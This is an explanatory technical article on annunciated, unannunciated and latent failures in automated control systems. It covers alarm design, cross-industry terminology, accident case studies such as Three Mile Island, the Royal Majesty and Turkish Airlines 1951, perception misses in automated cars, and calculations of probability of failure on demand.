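# Annunciated and unannunciated failures in automated control systems, and how alarm design affects operator response

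## What annunciated and unannunciated failures are

Automated control systems fly airliners, run chemical plants, hold ships in position and, increasingly, drive cars, and parts of them can fail. An annunciated failure is one that the system detects and reports to its operator, the person in charge of it, by a light, sound, vibration or message. An unannunciated failure is one that the system does not report, so the operator has to notice its effects or a test has to reveal it. The terms are related to the annunciator panel, a block of labelled lamps that shows pilots and control-room staff which piece of equipment has a problem. Engineers now use "annunciation" for any signal with the same purpose.

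### A tank with one level sensor

A 10-cubic-metre water tank can illustrate the difference between annunciated and unannunciated failures. The tank feeds a factory process, and a controller keeps it 60 percent full. A sensor sends the water level to the controller as an electric current, 4 milliamps for an empty tank and 20 for a full one. The controller opens the inlet valve when the level drops below 60 percent and closes it when the level rises above 60 percent. The same reading goes to a display in the control room and an alarm set at 90 percent.

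If the sensor's cable breaks, the result is an annunciated failure. The current falls to zero, a value that no water level can produce, so the controller rejects the reading, holds the valve in position and sounds an alarm. The display shows a cross in place of the number.

Now suppose instead that the sensor jams at 58 percent, a reading that looks normal. The controller opens the valve slightly to make up the missing 2 percent, gets the same reading back, and opens it further. The water rises while the display stays at 58, and the 90 percent alarm does not sound because it uses the same reading. Once water is coming in 0.2 cubic metres a minute faster than it leaves, the 4.2 cubic metres of space above the 58 percent level fill in 21 minutes. The operator may first learn of the failure from water on the floor. A reading that looks valid but is wrong is a misleading indication. It is worse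 than a blank display, which at least prompts someone to go and look.

Some failures have no alarm of their own and are noticed through their effects. GlobalSpec's *Troubleshooting*, a technician's handbook, gives the example of a tank inlet valve that shuts when it fails. The tank level falls, and an operator or a low-level alarm detects the drop. The alarm annunciates only the low level, so the operator still has to work out that the valve caused it.

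Protective equipment is different because it does nothing until something else goes wrong. For example, the tank might have a float switch near the rim that cuts off the inflow if the water gets that high. If the switch seizes, the tank runs as before, and the failure may go unnoticed for years, until somebody tests the switch or the water reaches it. This is a latent failure, which stays hidden until a test, a second failure or a demand on the failed part exposes it. The jammed sensor is also an unannunciated failure, but its effects appear within the hour.

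### The operator as supervisor

In this example, the operator chooses the tank level, the controller works the inlet valve from minute to minute, and the operator watches and steps in only when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. Its drawback is that the operator relies on a display that reads 58 percent, whereas someone filling the tank by hand would look into it now and then.

Pilots using an autopilot are in the same position. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on approving autopilots, treats the indications and controls a pilot needs to "manage and supervise" the autopilot as part of the autopilot itself. When the autopilot disengages, the pilot has to take over at once, so the rules require a visual warning and an aural one, with a sound distinct from every other in the cockpit. The sound should continue until the pilot silences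 it or re-engages the autopilot. If only one channel of a multiple-channel autopilot disengages, a lesser alert is enough. The FAA also does not accept the position of the selector switch as evidence that the autopilot is engaged, presumably because the switch shows what the pilot selected, and the autopilot may have disengaged since.

### The process, the automation and the alarm

Three things can fail in the tank system. The process can fail, for example if the tank leaks. The automation can fail, through a fault in the sensor, the controller or the valve it moves. The alarm system can also fail, which is odd because it changes nothing at first. The water stays at the right level and the controller keeps working, but the horn no longer works.

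The safety consultancy exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010) defines a related term, "annunciation failure", as a failure that leaves the safety function intact but damages the ability to detect later faults, such as the breakdown of an internal diagnostic circuit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment for large aeroplanes, treats the loss of an annunciation as a failure condition in its own right. It classifies that loss as "major", the third of five grades of severity, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. If a failure would be catastrophic when the crew are not alerted to it, the manufacturer must show that the failure and the loss of its annunciation together are "extremely improbable", which the guidance equates with one in a billion per flight hour.

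That arithmetic works only if the two losses are independent. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a companion document on cockpit alarms, therefore calls for manufacturers to look for any single failure that could disable both a function and its alarm. In the tank, a failure of the only sensor disables both the controller and the 90 percent alarm. A second sensor wired only to the alarm would have detected the overfill.

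Some signals may still not reach anyone. FAA guidance sorts cockpit alerts by urgency. Warnings and cautions require the crew's immediate awareness and must reach them through two senses, usually sight and hearing. An advisory can be visual only, in a place the crew should scan from time to time. A "status" indication ranks below these. It is visual, calls for no alert or response, and crews sometimes use it only to decide whether the aeroplane can leave on its next flight. If a lamp of that kind were on a cabinet behind the tank operator, and no procedure required anyone to check it, an engineer would be satisfied that the plant reports its sensor faults, but the operator would be no better informed than without the lamp.

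An ambiguous alarm has a similar effect. If one horn serves forty different alarms and no message accompanies it, the operator learns that something is wrong but not what or where. The FAA gives the example of a fire warning for one engine that pilots could mistake for a fire in another, and misreading that warning could be more dangerous than missing it.

### Six steps from failure to action

These in-between cases are easier to place once the response to a failure is broken into steps. Take the broken cable again:

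1. **Failure.** The cable breaks.
2. **Machine detection.** The controller finds a current outside the range of 4 to 20 milliamps.
3. **Annunciation.** The horn sounds and a message appears.
4. **Noticing.** The operator, who was on the telephone, hears the horn and reads the message.
5. **Diagnosis.** The operator works out that the signal has gone and the water has not.
6. **Action.** The operator takes over the valve by hand and sends a colleague to look into the tank.

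The chain stops after step 3 for the faint horn and the unwatched lamp, and before step 2 for the jammed sensor. An operator can also join the chain at step 4 without an alarm, by hearing the overflow or wondering why the inlet valve is wide open.

Designers treat detecting a fault and annunciating it as separate jobs. NASA's *Detect And Annunciate Faults*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft, lists them as two capabilities and requires both. The FAA's safety-assessment guidance also covers the crew's response. When the safety case depends on crew action, the guidance has the manufacturer verify that the system provides the indication (including that its sensors and logic cover the various phases of flight and causes of failure), that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the required action in time.

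The standard of proof is much lower for the human half of the chain than for the machine half. The same guidance states that numerical estimates of crew error are not currently feasible. If specialists judge that the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the corrective action. A manufacturer may therefore have to argue about one-in-a-billion events up to step 3, then rely on expert judgement from step 4 onward, backed in complex cases by simulator or flight tests. That may be the best certification can do, but safety then depends heavily on how people actually respond to alarms and to their absence.

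### The same idea under other names

Industries use different terms for these failures, and the terms are only roughly equivalent. In aviation, the nearest official term to "unannunciated" is "latent", which the FAA defines as "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". Chemical engineers call failures revealed or unrevealed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes a revealed failure as one that an alarm or indicator makes apparent immediately or almost immediately. An unrevealed failure, according to its glossary, may lie dormant until thorough testing finds it. Driving researchers call an automation failure that comes with no alert a silent failure.

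Engineers who build electronic safety systems mostly follow IEC 61508, an international standard that classifies failures as detected or undetected and as dangerous or safe. A dangerous failure stops the safety function from working when needed, and a safe failure triggers it when it isn't needed. *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the four combinations. The combination that worries engineers is "dangerous undetected", a critical failure, such as the seized float switch, that nothing reports and that stays hidden until the next test or real emergency.

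The oil and shipping industries prefer the term "hidden". The entry *Hidden Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, the drilling contractors' glossary, quotes an International Maritime Organization definition written for ships that hold position by computer. The definition's examples include standby equipment and backup power supplies. The entry also quotes ISO/TR 12489, an ISO technical report that lists hidden, covert, dormant, unrevealed and undetected as synonyms.

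They are not really synonyms, because the definitions draw the line at different steps of the chain.

| Field | The failure is known | The failure is not known | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (FAA) | annunciated | latent | Detection and annunciation when the failure occurs |
| Process safety (AIChE) | revealed | unrevealed | Whether an alarm or indicator soon makes it apparent |
| IEC 61508, as exida reads it | detected | undetected | Whether automatic self-tests find it |
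| ISO/TR 12489 | immediately revealed, overt, evident | hidden, covert, dormant | Whether staff can tell at once |
| Driving research | announced | silent | Whether the car alerts the driver |

The clearest mismatch occurs when a computer detects a failure but no person is told about it. An aeroplane may carry several sensors for one quantity, and when one fails the others can continue without it. The FAA accepts that such a failure need not produce an alert, although the failure of a lone sensor should. If the computer's self-tests have caught the failure, a safety engineer would call it "detected", even though it is unannunciated to the pilot. Whether it is also "latent" depends on how one reads the "or" in the FAA's definition. Designers may also deliberately suppress an alert during take-off, when distracting the crew could be more hazardous than leaving them uninformed.

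In the opposite mismatch, people notice a failure that no alarm reports. The FAA accepts the aeroplane's own behaviour, such as buffeting, in place of a warning. Lundteigen and Rausand class the unwanted closure of a shutdown valve as "safe undetected", even though a closed valve may stop production, which somebody will surely notice. That label fits poorly with the ISO wording they also quote, which defines an undetected failure as one not immediately evident to staff.

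Sources disagree most about whether a failure found by a periodic test counts as detected. For exida, "detected" covers only what automatic diagnostics find, and anything found in a proof test (a periodic test for failures the self-tests miss), an inspection or normal operation is "revealed". Iddir (2015), summarising the same standard, IEC 61508, for French engineers, counts periodic tests and operator intervention as forms of detection. The ISO report is closer to exida, since its note, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, excludes failures found by periodic tests from those immediately revealed. So if an annual test finds the seized float switch, one reader of IEC 61508 calls the failure detected and another calls it undetected. Comparing two manufacturers' figures for the share of failures "detected" therefore requires knowing which meaning each uses. The stricter meaning is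 more useful for safety, because a switch that seizes the day after its annual test gives no protection until the next one.

Terms for the signal itself are also used inconsistently. The FAA uses "alert", "annunciation" and "indication" interchangeably in its safety-assessment guidance, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) lists FAA documents that appear to use "alert" for both normal and abnormal conditions.

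### Four outcomes of a monitor

A monitor is the device or software that watches a system and triggers an alarm. In the tank, it is the logic that compares the water level with 90 percent. The water may or may not be above that mark, and the alarm may or may not be sounding, which gives four possibilities. If the water is too high and the alarm sounds, that is a true alarm. If the alarm sounds with the water at 60 percent, that is a false alarm. If the water is too high and no alarm sounds, that is a miss. If the level is normal and no alarm sounds, that is correct silence, which accounts for nearly all of the time in a well-run plant.

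False alarms differ from nuisance alarms, which are technically correct but call for no action. If technicians deliberately fill the tank to 92 percent to rinse it, the alarm that follows is a nuisance. The FAA distinguishes the two by cause. A false alert comes from a failure in the alerting system or its sensor, while a nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed but sounds when it is inappropriate or unnecessary. The two schemes mostly agree, but they differ when, for example, incoming water sloshes and briefly pushes a working sensor's reading above 90 percent in a tank that is 85 percent full. Under the first scheme the alarm is false because the tank is not 90 percent full, but under the FAA's it is a nuisance because nothing has broken.

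A designer can trade one kind of error for another. Setting the alarm at 80 percent gives earlier notice of a real overfill but lets slosh trigger more false alarms, and setting it at 95 percent does the reverse. The FAA asks for as much detection of genuine failures as current technology allows and as few false indications as possible. Both aims are reasonable, but for a given sensor, improving one worsens the other. The alarm's positive predictive value, the fraction of alarms that are true, depends on this setting and on how rare real overfills are.

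Pilots sometimes need to silence an alarm set off by a fault in the alerting system. The rule text in FAA (2022) requires a means of doing this that nobody can use by accident or habit, and a clear sign in the cockpit that the alert is suppressed. Without that sign, the crew could later assume that a disabled alarm is working and has detected no problem.

The tank operator has no such sign. A miss and a correct silence look the same from the control room. The display reads 58 percent and the horn is quiet, whether the water is at 58 percent or a few centimetres below the rim. Some failures don't count as misses because no monitor covers them. If the tank leaked slowly from its base and the controller let in more water to compensate, no alarm would sound, even if every alarm in the plant were working.

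## Why some failures raise no alarm

An alarm sounds only when a monitor compares two things and they don't match. The tank's 90 percent alarm compares a reading with a fixed limit, as does the test that caught the broken cable. NASA's guidance for spacecraft software recommends such limit checks for temperature, pressure and voltage. It also recommends them for trends, so that a reading that is still acceptable but getting worse can raise an alarm. A limit check cannot catch a wrong reading inside the permitted range, such as the 58 percent reading from the jammed sensor.

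A second sensor can catch a false reading that would otherwise raise no alarm. If one sensor reads 58 and the other 71, and the alarm is set for a difference of more than 5 points, the operator learns that one is wrong, but not which. A third sensor allows voting. With readings of 58, 71 and 72, the controller can use the middle value and report the sensor that disagrees with the other two. Voting fails when two sensors go wrong together, for example because sludge has clogged both. The controller then reports the good sensor as the faulty one.

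A plausibility check compares a reading with what physics allows. Suppose the tank has flow meters on its inlet and outlet. The check computes

discrepancy = change in measured volume − (inflow − outflow) × time

With the sensor jammed and water entering 0.2 cubic metres a minute faster than it leaves, the volume should rise by half a cubic metre in two and a half minutes, but the sensor shows no rise. An alarm set to sound when the expected and measured changes differ by half a cubic metre would sound then, more than 18 minutes before the overflow. The same check would catch a leak from the base of the tank. However, small meter errors add up. If the inflow and outflow meters differ by 0.01 cubic metres a minute when the true flows are equal, the alarm will sound falsely after 50 minutes. The designer can prevent this by restarting the sum every half hour, but then a leak as slow as the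 meter error would never trigger the alarm.

A watchdog timer restarts the computer or raises an alarm if the program stops sending it a signal at regular intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second. This catches a program that has frozen, but not one that runs on schedule and produces wrong results. NASA's guidance therefore also calls for software that detects its own overrunning tasks and corrupted memory. It also calls for tests in which engineers inject faults to see whether the alarms go off, though these tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to inject.

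### A lamp that showed the command: Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to the steam system stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Marsh explains in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (2023), heat was no longer leaving the reactor's cooling circuit, so the pressure rose until a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The plant was still behaving as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell again, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

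The control room at Three Mile Island had a lamp for the valve that stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and discounted other signs of a leak. The leak went on for more than two hours.

After the valve stuck open, emergency pumps started automatically and injected 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators, who did not know about the leak, saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit. They worried that the system was filling up and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core was then uncovered for long periods. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve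 open.

The same type of failure had already happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, and operators there also interfered with the emergency injection. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the leak ended after about 20 minutes when a backup valve, the block valve, closed off the line. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

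While the one lamp that mattered was misleading, more than 100 other alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms ran more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that even before the accident there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators said that a maintenance tag had covered the indicator lamp of an emergency water valve. The plant's designers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but left it unresolved. One commissioner, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, argued in a separate statement that the plant's instruments had enough range to diagnose the accident, but the control room displayed only part of that range. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil producers' association IOGP, advises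 that plant safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

The obvious remedy is a switch on the valve that reports its position, with an alarm that sounds if the valve has not reached the commanded position within a set time. Kemble (2022), in *Final element failure alarms*, considered whether chemical plants should add such alarms to their automatic shutdown systems. The signals often exist already, so adding an alarm may only require ticking a box in the software. But the switch may show only that the actuator (the motor or piston that drives the valve) has moved. The operator needs to know whether the dangerous level has stopped rising, and it may still be rising if the actuator is faulty or the valve leaks when shut.

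Kemble has other doubts about an alarm for a failed shutdown. A shutdown system acts after the operator's own attempts have failed, so there may be no time left to respond to the alarm. A shutdown also sets off many other alarms, which could hide this one. And operators may come to treat the alarm's absence as proof that the shutdown worked, and stop checking. He leaves the decision to each plant. At Three Mile Island, though, the case for the alarm looks strong, because the operators had more than two hours and a working block valve.

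### A fallback mode with a one-second chirp: Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, steered by an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. Within an hour the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. This estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west.

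The receiver did report the change. It gave a one-second series of chirps like those of a wristwatch and showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. It also changed a marker in its data stream from "valid" to "invalid" and closed an electrical switch meant for an external alarm, but no alarm was connected. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them.

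The autopilot did not respond to the "invalid" marker. Its manufacturer expected a GPS receiver with no satellites to send blank fields or stop sending, and the software accepted any position from a device labelled as GPS. The receiver's manufacturer had interpreted the same industry data standard differently. Each design was defensible by itself, but the mismatch between them let the failure go undetected.

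The autopilot also had a comparison monitor, which should have been the best defence on the bridge. It sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. But both positions were now calculated by dead reckoning from heading and speed, so they could match while the ship drifted away from both. Milder GPS trouble had been easier to detect. On earlier voyages, interference had made the position jump about for a few minutes, which usually set off the alarm. When the signal was lost completely, the track stayed smooth and the alarm did not sound.

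The ship's Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land, provided an independent position throughout. The autopilot could take only one source at a time and did not compare GPS with Loran-C, so the officers had to do it themselves. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found the positions about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the GPS error of at least 15 miles that the master found that night, because the drift had been building for more than a day.

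The bridge crew received other evidence during the last few hours. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without sighting it by eye. The second officer did not see the next buoy, but told the master he had because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the route and, later, blue and white water ahead. A depth alarm normally set at 3 metres should have sounded over the shoals in the final hour, but investigators later found it set at zero, the setting used in port.

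The ship ran aground at 22:25 on 10 June, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was and more than 33 hours after the GPS first lost its satellites. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

An alarm connected to the unused switch, sounding until somebody acknowledged it, would probably have prevented the grounding. But it would also have sounded during every brief dropout, even though these ended on their own within minutes. A ten-minute delay would have filtered out most of them and still left the crew more than a day to respond. A comparison with Loran-C would also have helped, provided the limit allowed for the normal difference between the two systems, which near Bermuda was up to a mile, many times the autopilot's 200-metre limit.

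### A wrong reading marked as valid: Turkish Airlines 1951

The Royal Majesty's receiver marked its data as invalid, but a faulty sensor can also send wrong data without marking it. On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 flying as Turkish Airlines 1951 was approaching Amsterdam when the reading from its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, suddenly dropped from about 1,950 feet to minus 8. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the aeroplane's systems accepted this reading as valid. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, took its height from the left altimeter, so it switched to the mode used just before touchdown and reduced thrust to idle.

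The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was working, and kept the aeroplane on the descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. Two automatic systems were flying the same approach using heights that differed by nearly 2,000 feet, and the pilots received no alert about the difference.

The crew's displays showed the word "RETARD", the normal label for the autothrottle's landing mode. The altimeter fault had also set off a landing-gear warning earlier in the descent, and the captain had connected that warning with the radio altimeter, but nothing in the cockpit indicated that the autothrottle depended on the same instrument. The low thrust also looked normal at first, because the aeroplane had joined the descent path from above and needed to lose both height and speed. The stall warning came at about 460 feet, more than a minute after the engines went to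 idle, and the crew could not recover. Nine of the 135 people aboard died.

A plausibility check would have helped, because no aeroplane loses 1,950 feet in an instant. A limit check would not have helped much, because minus 8 feet is close to what a radio altimeter reads on a runway. Comparing the two altimeters would also have helped, and later versions of the autothrottle software do this before entering the landing mode. As with the tank, comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. The safe response is to disengage the automatic function and tell the pilots, who then have to control the thrust themselves at low height. That is still much better than finding out from the stall warning. The 737 MAX crashes, in which a flight-control function acted on one faulty sensor, were a later example of the same weakness.

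### A controller that compensated: China Airlines 006

Every sensor can be correct and the fault can still stay hidden, as with the tank's slow leak, because a good controller cancels its effects. Suppose the inlet valve can supply 0.5 cubic metres of water a minute and the factory uses 0.3. The controller can then hold the level at 60 percent against any leak up to 0.2 cubic metres a minute. At 0.25 the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall. Engineers call the most that a controller can do its authority. In symbols, if the disturbance is *d* and the authority left to oppose it is *U*, then

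uncorrected disturbance = 0 when *d* ≤ *U*, and *d* − *U* when *d* > *U*

When water leaks out, the controller adjusts the valve to hold the water level steady, so a level alarm does not sound until the controller can no longer compensate. The leak can be seen from the start in the valve's position, which changes as the controller responds.

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP, flight 006 from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine lost power. The crew knew about the engine, but no alarm warned them how much the autopilot was compensating for it. The left engines were now pushing the nose to the right, which a pilot would normally correct with the rudder. The autopilot did not control the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, and it had to turn the wheel further as the aeroplane slowed.

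For the next few minutes the aeroplane stayed nearly level while the crew dealt with the engine and the falling airspeed. Then the autopilot reached its limit and the aeroplane began to roll right. By the time the captain had disconnected the autopilot and looked for the horizon, the attitude displays showed such an extreme position that the crew thought the instruments had failed. The aeroplane fell about 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes before the captain regained control below the clouds. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured. In 1986 US investigators attributed the loss of control to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

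That finding is partly fair, but the autopilot was keeping the pitch and roll readings normal. The control wheel was a better clue, because it was turned well to the left in level flight, but nobody had a hand on it. An alarm on the controller's effort, such as one that sounds when the wheel stays more than halfway over for 20 seconds, would have drawn attention to it. The threshold is hard to choose. Turbulence or uneven fuel can also require a lot of control and set off an alarm with a low threshold, while a threshold close to the limit leaves little time to act. Such an alarm also doesn't identify the cause. In the tank example, a wide-open valve could mean a leak or just high demand from the factory.

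### An alarm with no power: Northwest 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255, an MD-82, began its take-off from Detroit with retracted flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that an airliner extends to fly at low speed. It crashed seconds after lifting off, killing 154 of the 155 people aboard and two on the ground. US investigators found in 1988 that the crew had not carried out the taxi checklist, which included a check of the flaps.

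The MD-82 had an alarm that should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps in the wrong position. It did not sound because it had no electrical power. Investigators could not establish why the power was missing. A circuit breaker might have tripped, someone might have pulled it, or it might have stopped passing current while looking normal.

The flaps worked, so the only equipment failure that mattered was a latent one in the alarm. The cockpit had a lamp to show that the warning system had failed, but the lamp did not light when the system lost its input power. The investigators recommended changing the lamp so that it would.

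Engineers can make such failures raise an alarm by using a fail-safe circuit, in which a steady current holds the alarm off. If a wire breaks or the supply fails, the current stops and the alarm sounds. The alarm needs a second power source, such as a battery, so that it can still sound when the main supply fails. The tank's level sensor works on the same principle. It sends 4 milliamps even when the tank is empty, so zero current indicates a fault. But loose connectors and brief power cuts also set off the alarm, and people who hear enough false alarms may disconnect it.

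A fail-safe circuit also covers only the part of the alarm that carries the current, so it does not reveal a torn loudspeaker or a flap sensor stuck at "extended". The crew could detect these faults with a full test, in which they deliberately create the wrong configuration shortly before take-off and listen for the warning.

### Perception software that misses an object

In all these accidents, the missing information existed somewhere, whether in the position of a valve, a second altimeter or a turned wheel. Automated cars are a harder case. Their software learns from labelled examples to find cars, people and signs in camera images, and it sometimes fails to detect an object that is there. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a mismatch between the road and the car's internal picture of it. The car either doesn't detect the hazard or plans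 a path that conflicts with it, and it doesn't issue a takeover request in either case.

A sensor monitor like the one in the tank would not detect this failure, because the camera works and the image is sharp. Most perception software attaches a confidence score to each object it reports, but if it reports no object, it produces no low score that could trigger an alarm.

The scores can also be high for the wrong reasons. A common design gives each category a raw score *z* and converts the raw scores to percentages:

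share of category *i* = e^(*zᵢ*) ÷ sum of e^(*zⱼ*) over all categories

If a car's software can label objects only as "car", "pedestrian" or "sign", it must give a mattress lying in the road one of those labels. If the raw scores are 6, 2 and 1, the software labels the mattress a car with 98 percent confidence. If the raw scores are −1, −5 and −6, which could mean that the image resembles none of the three, the confidence is still 98 percent, because it depends only on the differences between scores. The percentage compares the known categories with one another, so it cannot show that an object belongs to none of them.

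Researchers therefore build separate monitors, called out-of-distribution detectors, to flag inputs unlike those the software learned from. They judge a monitor by both its misses and its false alarms. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object and then showed it unfamiliar pictures. They set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5 percent of the familiar images. At that setting, the network's ordinary confidence score missed 34.7 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Their method, which rescales the raw scores and slightly alters each image before classifying it, missed 4.3 percent.

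These images were 32 by 32 pixels and the figures are old, so they don't indicate how often a car in 2026 misses a pedestrian, but they do show how demanding the job is. A camera that takes ten images a second, with 5 percent of ordinary images flagged, would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring three flagged images in a row would cut that to roughly one every 13 minutes if the errors were independent. But successive images of the same road look much alike, so false alarms would be more frequent than that, and an object missed in one image is likely to be missed in the next.

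Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can provide an independent check by detecting a solid object ahead even if the camera software can't identify it. The car can then brake or alert the driver when the two systems' readings conflict. But some hazards are hard for both systems to detect, and a car designed to brake for every unexplained echo will also brake for road signs and bridges.

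Wang and colleagues examined a remedy that uses the driver as the second sensor. A windscreen display draws a coloured box around each object the car has detected and a green line along its planned path. The driver can spot a miss when a pedestrian has no box or the green line runs through them. The researchers left out confidence figures to avoid overloading drivers. In simulator tests with staged misses, the boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most. However, the driver must still notice that a box is missing, which is harder than noticing a lamp come on. When a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked car, the display looks the same whether or not the software is about to detect them.

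## Calculating the risk of a failure nobody is told about

A seized float switch does no harm until the water reaches it, so the risk depends on how likely the switch is to have failed by then. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand. For a simple device, they estimate it from the rate of dangerous undetected failures, λ_DU, and the time between proof tests, T.

### Half the test interval

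Assume that the failure rate is constant, that every proof test finds any failure, and that technicians repair it at once. Straight after a test the switch works. At a time *t* later, the probability that it has failed is

P(*t*) = 1 − e^(−λ_DU × *t*) ≈ λ_DU × *t*

The approximation is good as long as the result is small. The probability climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λ_DU × T, drops back to zero at the next test and starts again. An overfill could come at any point on that line, so the figure to use is its average height:

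average = (1 ÷ T) × ∫₀ᵀ λ_DU × *t* d*t* = λ_DU × T ÷ 2

Put another way, a failure at a random moment between two tests goes undiscovered for half the interval on average.

Now replace the float switch with an electronic level sensor that shuts the inlet valve and also tests itself. Suppose its dangerous failures occur at a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 57 years, and the self-tests catch 60 percent of them. That percentage is the diagnostic coverage. The other 40 percent go unreported, so λ_DU is 8×10⁻⁷ per hour. With a proof test every year, or 8,760 hours,

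8×10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.5×10⁻³

The sensor would already have failed in about one of every 285 overfills. If the controller lets the tank overfill once in ten years, an overfill with a failed sensor would happen about once in 2,900 years. Raising the coverage to 90 percent, or testing every three months at the original 60 percent, would cut the probability of failure on demand to 8.8×10⁻⁴. The plant can therefore choose whether to spend money on electronics or on technicians' time.

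Failures that the self-tests catch add little to the risk, provided somebody acts on the message. NTNU's *Pålitelighetsanalyse av sikkerhetsfunksjoner*, a set of Norwegian course slides on the reliability of safety functions, estimates that getting such equipment back into operation takes perhaps 12 to 24 hours. An unreported failure in the tank's sensor lasts 4,380 hours on average, so it removes as much protection as about 180 reported failures that each take a day to fix.

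Knowing about a failure doesn't restore the protection. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of devices, either of which can do the job alone. The devices are tested yearly, and repairs take a month. If the plant keeps running with both devices disconnected during a repair, the known downtime contributes 1.46×10⁻³ to the probability of failure on demand, compared with 2.56×10⁻⁵ from hidden failures. Keeping the working device in service reduces the contribution from known downtime to 3.7×10⁻⁵, and stopping the process during the repair eliminates it.

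These probabilities are hard to check against experience, especially for the owner of a single sensor. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with an undetected failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A site with 25 such components could expect to find a failure about every second year.

### Imperfect tests, dead self-tests and shared causes

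A proof test may miss some failures. A technician who tests the sensor by feeding it an artificial signal checks the electronics and the valve, but would not notice sludge on the part that touches the water. If the test finds a share *c* of the hidden failures, and the rest stay until the plant replaces the sensor after a time L, then

average ≈ *c* × λ_DU × T ÷ 2 + (1 − *c*) × λ_DU × L ÷ 2

With 60 percent coverage, a test that finds 90 percent of hidden failures, and replacement every ten years, the result is 6.7×10⁻³, nearly double the figure for a perfect test. The 10 percent of hidden failures that the test misses contribute slightly more than everything else, because they stay hidden ten times as long. Testing twice a year would reduce the total only to 5.1×10⁻³, so a test that finds more failures would help more here than more frequent testing.

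The self-test can also fail first, and from then on the sensor's "detected" failures go unreported too. If the yearly proof test includes the self-test, the added risk is small, because two things have to go wrong in the right order within one year. The average probability of that is about

λ_S × λ_DD × T² ÷ 6

where λ_S is the failure rate of the self-test and λ_DD is the rate of the failures it should catch. With λ_S at 10⁻⁶ per hour and 60 percent coverage, this adds 1.5×10⁻⁵, less than half a percent of the original 3.5×10⁻³.

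At the same failure rate, a self-test that nobody ever checks has a one-in-six chance of failing within 20 years. A sensor whose self-test has failed has a probability of failure on demand of 8.8×10⁻³, whatever coverage the manufacturer claimed. That is two and a half times the calculated figure for the sensor with 60 percent coverage and ten times the figure for the one with 90 percent, so the calculation depends more on a working self-test when the diagnostics are better.

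A second sensor looks like an inexpensive way to make the protection much more reliable. If either sensor can shut the valve, both must fail before the protection is lost, and the average probability of this is (λ_DU × T)² ÷ 3. For the tank, that is 1.6×10⁻⁵, more than 200 times better than one sensor. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using FTA* points out that squaring the single-sensor average gives (λ_DU × T)² ÷ 4, which is too low. The error arises because both sensors are least reliable at the same time, just before the test.

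The larger error is to treat the sensors as independent, when the same sludge can coat both. The usual correction assumes that a fraction β of failures hit all the sensors at once and adds a term for them:

average ≈ ((1 − β) × λ_DU × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ_DU × T ÷ 2

With β at 10 percent, the result is 3.6×10⁻⁴. The second sensor reduces the risk by a factor of about 10 instead of 200, and shared causes account for 96 percent of the remaining risk. Lundteigen and Rausand find that shared causes contribute about 87 percent of the risk when three sensors act on a two-out-of-three vote.

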